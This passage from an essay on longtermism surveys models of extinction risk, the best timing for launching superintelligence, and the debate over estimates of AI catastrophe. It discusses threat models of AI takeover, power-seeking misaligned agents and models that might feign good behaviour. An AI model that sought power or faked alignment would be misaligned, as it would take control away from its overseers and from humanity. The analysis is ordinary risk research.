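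*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the estimate was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog extends this reasoning. The post supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, gets that far without another. Together these make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if survival guaranteed safety. But a 0.01% chance that the future holds Bostrom's 10⁵² people gives an expected population of 10⁴⁸. Cutting the risk by one in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation, or 10²⁶ after dividing by 100. The post handles declining birth rates similarly,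 arguing that a 1% chance that our descendants do try to fill space lowers the estimate by only another factor of 100.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that critics make a general error by assuming that the probability of a larger future falls in exact proportion to its size, so that the two cancel. On this view, any doubt about that relationship makes the expected value very large again. The post adds that even a civilisation that could last only 10,000 years might create enormous numbers of happy digital minds, and that the chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else.

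Some of these steps deserve more confidence than others. Assigning a 10% chance to a safe future involves no tiny probabilities and is a good reply to Thorstad's Simple Model. The claim that the expected value stays large enough after any correction relies on a figure of 10⁵² people, and that is fanatical reasoning. Someone who ignores very small probabilities can accept the first argument and reject the second.

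Commenters made two further objections. Arepo pointed out that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, because the chance is never zero, and actions can no longer be compared. He preferred to argue that a civilisation spread over many star systems would be very hard to destroy. mhendric objected that the repaired case will attract fewer donors than the original and offers nothing to anyone who does not believe in superintelligence. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The repaired case is that a dangerous technology, used well, will remove every other danger, and that people may then choose to have enormous numbers of descendants.

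### Tarsney's expanding civilisation

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* builds uncertainty about the risk into its model. The challenge is that our influence on the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects matter more.

As Thorstad describes the model, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, about what good global health work achieves. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then settles space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it reaches adds a twentieth of the value of life on Earth today. Each year there is a constant chance *r* that something ends civilization or cancels the difference the money made. The long-term project has the higher expected value if *r* is below 0.0135%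 per year, or about 1.3% per century.

Thorstad objects that the assumed speed of expansion is too high, because settlers need time to build up a planet before their descendants have any reason to leave it. If each new colony takes a thousand years to mature and the next star is five light-years away, expansion proceeds at a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The threshold then falls to about 0.145% per century, making it nine times stricter.

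The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of speed and time, so the expected value grows roughly with the cube of the speed and falls with the fourth power of the risk. Travelling twenty times slower divides the expected value by about 8,000, and a risk a little over nine times lower makes up for it, which explains that ninefold change. Because the value rises so steeply as the risk falls, uncertainty about r greatly strengthens the longtermist case. At a tenth of the threshold risk, the long-term project is worth about 10,000 times as much as the health project, so a one-in-10,000 credence in a risk that low is enough to make the two projects equal in expected value.

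Tarsney gives longtermism qualified support. The case looks robust if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, but on some reasonable views about the world, nearly all of the expected value depends on those probabilities.

### Rethink Priorities' models

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries. It also lets an action's effect last for any length of time, called its *persistence*. A law that limits AI computing power might last until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. In the model, risk can stay constant, fall gradually, drop after one dangerous period, or rise again in a second one.

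The standard example is an action that lowers the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The results below are in years of life on Earth as it is now, with about eight billion people:

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Gradually falling | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| One dangerous period | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 |
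| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 |

The largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest. Assuming a time of perils multiplies the value of reducing extinction risk by only 18 if value is constant over time, but by more than 100,000 if value grows with the cube of time. So neither a time of perils nor cubic growth raises the figure much without the other. A second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing the risk by only about a fifth.

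In the report, each year of life on Earth is worth about 6.8 billion years of healthy life, so the smallest figure, 0.0005 years of life on Earth, is worth about 3.4 million. At $100 per year of healthy life, that would justify spending $340 million. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $10 million would reduce the risk from AI by one part in 10,000. If AI were most of the total risk, the project would be cost-effective even in the worst scenario.

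Making a reduction in extinction risk last longer adds the most value in the early years. If value stays constant over time and there is only one dangerous period, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth fifty times as much as one that lasts a year, but one that lasts 500 years is worth only about 117 times as much, because the danger passes before the 500 years are over. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions affect the risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later.

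The other Rethink Priorities reports in the series question whether anyone should use expected values to compare such projects. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies several formal models of risk aversion to cost-effectiveness estimates for different causes. Some models strengthen the case for existential risk work and others favour global health. As a simplified example, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 10¹⁴ future lives, so it saves a billion lives in expectation. Buchak's method squares the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is that the money saves no one, the value falls to 10,000 lives.

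- Someone who is cautious about *the difference they make* squares one in 100,000. The project is now worth 10,000 lives, while bednets save 250,000 for the same money. They choose bednets, although the expected value of the AI project is a billion lives.
- Someone who is cautious about *how the world turns out* gives extra weight to extinction, the worst result. If the baseline risk is small, the same project is worth almost twice its expected value, and they choose it even more readily.

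The first person wants to avoid wasting a donation, while the second wants to insure humanity against extinction. If the future held 10²⁴ lives, even the first person would choose the AI project. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the series, Clatterbuck (2024) adds that the choice of model also affects which existential risk projects to fund, though some projects are worth funding under every model.

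*Charting the precipice*, David Rhys Bernard's report for the Rethink Priorities series, examines the time of perils hypothesis. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a forum review of the series, he found at least 18 controversial premises that the hypothesis may require. If the premises were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 2%. They are probably not independent, and there may be routes to safety that don't need them all, so these figures only illustrate how a long chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. A 2% chance would still give an expected gain of about 4v in the example above, forty times the gain in Thorstad's constant-risk model.

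### What anyone could measure

Lasting risk is the most important input and the hardest to measure. Fossils show that some species survive for hundreds of millions of years, which limits how large natural risks can be, but they contain no evidence about a species that builds its own weapons and may soon build minds more capable than its own. We could study narrower questions, such as whether defences against engineered viruses keep pace with the means of making them, or whether control methods that work on today's AI systems still work on stronger ones. Good answers would justify moving a credence from 2% to 10%, say, but would not show what the risk will be in the year 5000.

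Growth in value is almost as hard to estimate. Demographers can check their projections against births every year, but those projections cover people living on Earth under roughly present conditions. Most of the value in the large estimates comes from space settlement and digital minds, and there are no data on how fast a population of digital minds would grow.

Persistence is the most promising input to study. Historians could measure how long arms treaties, safety regulators and international bodies lasted, and estimate how often someone else would soon have created an equivalent. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses evidence of this kind to argue that the effects of efforts to prevent extinction will probably fade. Its evidence is that the effects of interventions fade within years or decades where researchers can measure them accurately,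 as in global health. The analogy is imperfect because extinction is permanent, while the effects of a missed vaccination programme usually aren't. But the objection applies well to a law or an agency that delays a catastrophe by a decade.

How much a given amount of spending reduces the risk matters as much as any of these, since every model multiplies by it and none includes an estimate of it. If a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk from AI, AI safety compares well with bednets even in several of the models that sceptics built. If it removes a ten-thousandth of that, the case again depends on the value of the long-term future. Researchers could test parts of such an estimate by checking whether past spending produced methods that AI companies adopted and whether those methods prevented failures.

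## Models of AI timing that count only people alive today

The models in the last section all count future people. So did Bostrom at the end of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the main moral priority, from an impersonal point of view, is to reduce existential risk and reach a future that makes good use of humanity's "cosmic endowment". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves future people out and asks when people now alive should want someone to launch a superintelligent system, if all that matters is how long and how well they themselves live. Comparing the two approaches shows how much the case for slowing AI depends on counting future people.

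### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to risky heart surgery, whereas people who want to stop it often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery patient may die on the operating table, but will also die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine that reverses ageing could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People with that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

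(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the size of the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60). That is still above the 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment that the median leader gave in the February 2026 survey.

### How long to wait

The simple model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting has a cost, because some of the people it would have saved die in the meantime. In his model it pays to wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

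(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by 5% of its value each year, r is about 0.051 and the threshold is 32%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 8.8 years to fall that far. The formula gives these waits for other cases:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
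|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 18 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

When safety work goes fast, a short wait is enough. When it goes very slowly, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching early is better unless the risk is extreme. Even someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, with an initial risk estimate of 99% and expected safety progress of 5% a year, would want a 22-year delay rather than a permanent ban. Never launching would be best only if the risk were above 97% and safety work could not reduce it.

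Bostrom then adds complications. The table below starts with the 8.8-year case, and each row keeps the assumptions of the row above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | about 9 years | 31% |

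Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. A better life after launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it, and improving it further hardly changes how to do that. The last row reflects a common caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

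Bostrom also doubts that safety work will proceed at a steady pace. He expects a burst of progress soon after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work, and slower progress after a year or so. In many of his scenarios it is best to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers who can run safety tests do better still by launching soon after good results and holding back after bad ones, rather than fixing a date in advance.

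### The old, the sick and the worst off

Using an average obscures large differences between people. If the risk is again 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic formula implies that someone who expects to live ten more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live seventy should want to wait about 17 years. Real children would probably prefer to wait longer, since they are very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

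Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues, without putting a figure on it, that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and many of them would not live to see a safer one. The conclusion reverses if seventy years make a full life and further years add little, since the young then have the most to lose from an early launch and the old have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem unattractive now only because they usually bring illness and loneliness.

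He does not treat this as a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it might push research into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also sets aside future generations and the moral status of digital minds.

### Putting future generations back

The same kind of calculation works for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Such a person ignores individual deaths during the wait, so the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 1% per century and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 108 years, and the risk from AI at launch is 0.2%. If the chance is 20% per century, the best wait is about 48 years, and the risk at launch is 4%.

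Bostrom's basic model gives 8.8 years and 32% for the same AI system. Counting the long future therefore makes a very large difference to how long people should wait. The century-long figure probably overstates the gap, because it depends on safety research improving at the same rate for a hundred years. But people who count only those alive today would still accept a risk of everyone dying that a longtermist would find appalling.

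### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett (2026) goes further than Bostrom. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he argues that faster AI would bring billions of living people better medicine and greater wealth, and that claims about the distant future are too uncertain to outweigh this. He notes that experts with plenty of data disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years. He also argues that nobody would start a devastating war because of calculated benefits over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

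Barnett argues that the usual reason for treating extinction differently, its permanence, applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but intelligent life from Earth could still spread through space. He therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save.

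Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in a decade, but Bostrom's figure gives about 620 million deaths from all causes. Using the lower number does not change the conclusion in either of Barnett's examples.

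David Denkenberger objected in the comments that the replacement argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. Even a small difference, across a whole universe, would far outweigh eight billion lives. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone it, so the difference might be very brief on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said the stakes would still be astronomical if the probability were 99.9999999%. His argument would then rest on a one-in-a-billion chance, which is the sort of reasoning that critics of fanaticism reject. Someone who puts the chance of lasting human control at 5% has a much stronger reply to Barnett.

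Other commenters criticized the argument about people alive today. Toby Tremlett pointed out that someone might use AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone before AI systems could keep their own power stations running, which would leave nothing behind, as an asteroid might. Charlie Guthmann thought Barnett could not claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. He estimated that drugs take at least seven years to win approval and said most delays have little to do with a shortage of ideas.

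Barnett's case also rests on two empirical claims, that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers can perfect AI in isolation, but it does not show that AI should go faster. As titotal noted, people adapt less easily to rapid change than to gradual change. Engineers could also learn from a flaw in an early lift because it killed only the passengers. In January, Barnett saw no evidence that current models were feigning good behaviour. The OpenAI hacking incident that July does not prove that they were, but it makes their reliability harder to take for granted.

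### Consent, children and other people's wishes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responds with dismay to Bostrom's paper. He has long counted Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. His main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would go too far, because it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone gambles with everyone's lives.

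Lack of consent is a strong objection to a company launching AI on its own authority, even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right. A surgeon needs permission even for an operation that would lengthen the patient's life. It is less clear how consent bears on delay, because a majority that votes to wait also decides for a dying minority who would rather take the risk.

Häggström also doubts that life expectancy captures what living people want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd, and few would say even 1%. Many care about their children, their culture and the survival of humanity. Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier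 one to save their parents. He also acknowledges that people may have preferences about future generations, but his model leaves those preferences out.

This omission matters because a person-affecting view need not measure a good life by its length and comfort. If the view also counts whether living people's wishes are satisfied, the long future can matter because living people care about it, without assuming that possible people have interests. Falling birth rates suggest that many people do not place great weight on having descendants, but those people may still care whether humanity continues.

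If the model is changed slightly so that every living person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, the best wait in the basic case rises from about 9 years to 25, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 14%. Nobody has measured how strong this wish is, so the 25 years are only an illustration, but the example shows that someone can want a long delay without being a longtermist.

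Treating a chance that everyone dies as just another entry in an average also raises a problem of fairness. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of humanity that dies. The model therefore gives the same score to a 32% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 32% of people, chosen at random. Some readers objected online that almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, although it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Average life expectancy cannot explain why people would find that option monstrous or why it matters that some people survive.

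Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion as a mere calculation if anyone objects. Bostrom does state the restriction in his subtitle, near the start of the paper, and again at the opening of his conclusions. But his line that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence is easy to quote without that restriction, and Häggström worries that Amodei and others who run AI companies will be encouraged by it.

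### The assumed cure

The best launch date depends heavily on how many years a successful launch would add to people's lives. If it added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the best wait in the basic case would rise from 9 years to about 30, and the risk at launch would be 11%. A delay in receiving the extra years matters much less than a reduction in their number. If the full cure arrived ten years after launch, the risk that people should accept at launch would hardly change, because a later launch would delay the cure too.

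Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 a year would kill about 200 million of today's eight billion people in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, because most people alive now are young. With the actual rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a wait of 28 years and a risk at launch of 12%. That overcorrects, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. A more realistic answer for the basic case is between 9 and 28 years, longer than the single-digit delays he usually finds.

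Bostrom recognises that a medical breakthrough made without superintelligence would reduce the number of people who die while superintelligence is delayed. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could expect about as many deaths during fifty years of safety work as in ten years at present death rates. People who want both a long life and a safe launch therefore have a reason to fund research on ageing as well as on AI.

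### Pricing extinction for a social planner

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about wealth in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who can allow AI to take over the economy. Growth would then rise from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30%, but the AI might kill everyone at the outset. The planner adds up welfare over an endless future, discounting it, typically at 3% a year.

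The highest risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. On the assumption that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, welfare has an upper limit, however wealthy people become, and the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. This means a world without the new AI is already worth 99.7% as much as one where everything goes well, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from the new AI. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of welfare, there is no limit, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%.

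Under the second assumption, the planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sounds less extreme when growth is 30% a year, because living on an eighth of what one could have had is then like being about seven years behind. Actual spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of world consumption, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is colossally underinvesting in it.

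Growiec and Prettner do not restrict their concern to living people, but the distant future has little effect on their result. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after the first century carries about 5% of the weight if welfare stays level. Their model differs from Bostrom's mainly in the benefits it assumes from AI. In his model, AI gives people more than a thousand extra years of life, while in theirs it mostly makes them richer. They accept that an AI which reduced death rates would make the gamble more attractive, as the economist Charles Jones found in 2024. Someone who expects AI to bring great wealth but little life extension could therefore oppose building such systems at all without being a longtermist.

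### Paying for safety and paying for delay

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for spending on safety research does not carry over to a moratorium, because delaying AI may let people die whom it would have saved. If $1 billion of safety spending removed 1% of a 10% risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save eight million people alive today in expectation. A year's delay would have to lower the risk by eight times as much to offset that year's deaths, if AI could have prevented them all.

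If each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by 5%, one year removes one percentage point when the risk is 20% and half a point when it is 10%. Only the first reduction is large enough to make the delay worthwhile for people alive today. For someone who expects 10¹⁴ future people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least one part in 1.6 million. That person would favour waiting in both cases, unless the delay added other dangers.

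Concern for living people can still support a short pause, particularly late in development, when researchers have the finished system to study. The extra year or two that Amodei wants fits Bostrom's model fairly well. Concern for living people can support a pause of several decades only if the initial risk is very high, the medical gains are small, or people strongly want humanity to continue. Otherwise, the case for such a pause has to rely on people who do not exist yet.

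Safety work can also help people alive today more than choosing the best launch date does. In Bostrom's basic case, launching at once with a 50% risk gives an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 8.8 years raises that to about 774. If better research cut the risk by 20% a year instead of 5%, the best wait would be slightly shorter, at 7.3 years. The risk at launch would fall from 32% to 10%, and the average would rise to about 1,059 years. On these assumptions, even someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible for their own sake has good reason to fund research that makes it safer.

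## Whether estimates of extinction risk from AI are exaggerated

Every model in the last two sections took the probability of an AI catastrophe as an input, and the results depended heavily on it. Critics say that the usual estimates of this probability have no sound basis, that they are too high, and that the arguments behind them fail. People often treat these as one complaint, but each could be true without the others. For example, an estimate with no sound basis could be too low, and a bad argument could have a true conclusion.

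Little of the disagreement about extinction risk is about morality. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, guests differed mainly over what will happen and what would cause it. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Still, evidence about AI could in principle settle most of these guests' disagreements.

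### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that a car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid strikes to large ones because they can model how the frequency of strikes varies with asteroid size.

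People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. No theory gives an estimate either, since the outcome depends on future technology and politics.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close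 to zero.

A good record on other questions would not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore overestimate rare disasters a thousandfold for a whole career without anyone noticing. Cautious forecasters also have a reason to round up, because one of those rules gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens.

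Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that social factors inflate the estimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons forecasters might *underestimate* the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for legislation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how large the risk is.

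Their objection is also narrower than their title might suggest. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. The objection does not apply to a graduate choosing a career or a foundation choosing its grants.

### When the money has to go somewhere

The usual reply is that declining to estimate the risk still implies an estimate. A foundation with $1 billion has to spend it on something or keep it. Suppose it counts only people now alive and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. If that risk is about 0.31%, spending $100 on AI safety saves an expected 0.025 lives, the same as spending it on bednets. A foundation that chooses bednets is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than 0.31%.

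The reply is correct, but the foundation's choice reveals only a belief about the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the money would remove. Its staff might think the risk is 10% and that the money would do nothing to reduce it, or they might reject expected-value maximization.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving an estimate themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%. The remark was only an aside, but it suggests how hard it is to discuss a risk without saying how big it is.

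Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that do good at any plausible level of risk, which avoids some of the difficulty of estimating it. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy that works across the whole range has to work at the high end as well.

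Another reader raised a problem with the idea of baseline risk. "The risk if we do nothing" has a clear meaning for an asteroid, but AI exists only because people build it, and making a system do what its user wants is part of making a good product. Companies will therefore do some safety work whatever anyone else decides, and two forecasters who give different figures may just be assuming different amounts of this work.

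### Borrowing from other disasters

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), had already tried the approach that Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless. He collected classes of events that the arrival of AI far beyond human ability might belong to, and worked out how often events like these end in extinction. These are his averages for a fifty-year period:

| Comparison | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
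|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a much more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction from other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Human extinction from earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| A disaster that kills everyone, extrapolated from AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
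| All comparisons, weighted by how informative he finds them | 3.8% | 0.03% |

A few high estimates can dominate an ordinary average, while a geometric average gives much more influence to very low ones.

Each row also depends on choices about what to count. Half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a figure of 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven caused no such extinctions. Dividing by eight gives about 6%, and dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives about 0.1%. Fossil evidence can't settle whether the right comparison is with humans, apes or primates.

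The estimates for inventions are even more sensitive to how many cases one counts, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that assumes little about the risk at first and updates on each case. After *n* dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). This is about 6% if one counts seven dangerous inventions and about 0.6% if one counts eighty.

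Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a very high or very low estimate depends on. Someone who thinks of AI as a new species will worry more than someone who thinks of it as another alleged threat. He concludes that, before considering more specific arguments, the chance of extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These probabilities are too high for concern about AI to be a Pascal's mugging, but most of the comparisons do not support a better-than-even chance of extinction.

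His estimates for takeover are much higher. He thinks AI might come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources humanity has now. Humans wiped out some species but took land from far more. If that pattern holds, people are more likely to survive with much less power than to go extinct.

The two averages in the bottom row fall on opposite sides of 0.31%, the level of risk at which AI safety and bednets are equal for someone who counts only people now alive. The ordinary average is twelve times that figure and the geometric average is a tenth of it. The choice of averaging method could therefore decide where the money goes, and few donors have an opinion about that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly take this as support. But the exercise also makes both extremes harder to defend, since a person with no other information would need a reason to say either 90% or one in a billion.

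### Reassessing published estimates

Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, included one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. One critic of the book, writing on the EA Forum, divided both risks into steps and guessed a probability for each. For AI the steps were:

- Within a century, someone builds AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything: 50%
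- It gains the power to take over from humanity: 10%
- It has a reason to take over: 10%
- It kills everyone or keeps control permanently: 10%

Multiplying these gives 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. For pandemics, the critic started with a 1% chance that a pathogen able to kill everyone is possible. Four more steps lowered the estimate to 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's.

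The low estimates for AI rest on the argument that human power has grown enormously over the past ten thousand years because people learned to cooperate in large groups and build on earlier work, while individual intelligence has hardly changed. An AI cleverer than any person would not automatically be able to do the same. The critic also doubted that an AI would necessarily try to maximise anything, since people often settle for what is good enough.

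A reader who disagreed used different guesses for the same four steps and got about 1%. The reader then objected that the steps describe a single AI overpowering everyone, when many AI systems might do it together. Replacing the second and third steps with a 10% chance that a large share of the world's AI systems want power and can take it raised the reader's estimate to 8%, close to Ord's figure. That was 160 times the critic's estimate, though both had the same evidence.

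Dividing a risk into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, whereas Ord never showed how he reached his number. But the method tends to push estimates down. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is hard to imagine properly. As one reader pointed out, if an AI has become able to dominate the world, it has probably taken people by surprise, so they are less likely to have made it safe. A list of steps also leaves out every route to disaster that its author did not think of. The critic did tell readers not to take the numbers very seriously.

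Thorstad has reassessed other people's estimates at greater length in a blog series called "Exaggerating the Risks". According to the blog's *Blog update*, the series covers climate change, then a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, then biological risk in nine posts. When Thorstad wrote that most experts were deeply sceptical of Ord's one-in-thirty figure for pandemics, a popular comment criticised him for it, though he thought the claim uncontroversial.

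In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that longtermists have exaggerated the risk from AI most, followed by pandemics. The size of the exaggeration might be even larger for climate change, which he thinks is very unlikely to kill everyone. He still considers climate change a terrible problem, and thinks people are wrong to neglect it just because it isn't an existential risk. Similarly, even if the chance of extinction from AI is tiny, AI could still do a great deal of damage, and safety work might be worth funding for that reason alone.

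Thorstad relies more on the burden of proof than on competing risk estimates. He thinks a claim such as "AI will probably disempower humanity" starts out implausible and needs strong evidence to raise its probability, so he examines the evidence offered for it.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Carlsmith's report gives the argument about power-seeking AI in six steps. In the 2021 version he also attached a probability to each step, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

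- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan and act: 65%
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%
- It is much harder to build ones that share our aims than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy: 40%
- Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways: 65%
- This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40%
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%

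The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth steps. People usually defend them with the idea of instrumental convergence, that some things, power above all, are useful for almost any goal. He finds three claims tangled up in it:

- Power would be *useful* to agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will *pursue* power.
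- Many of them will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

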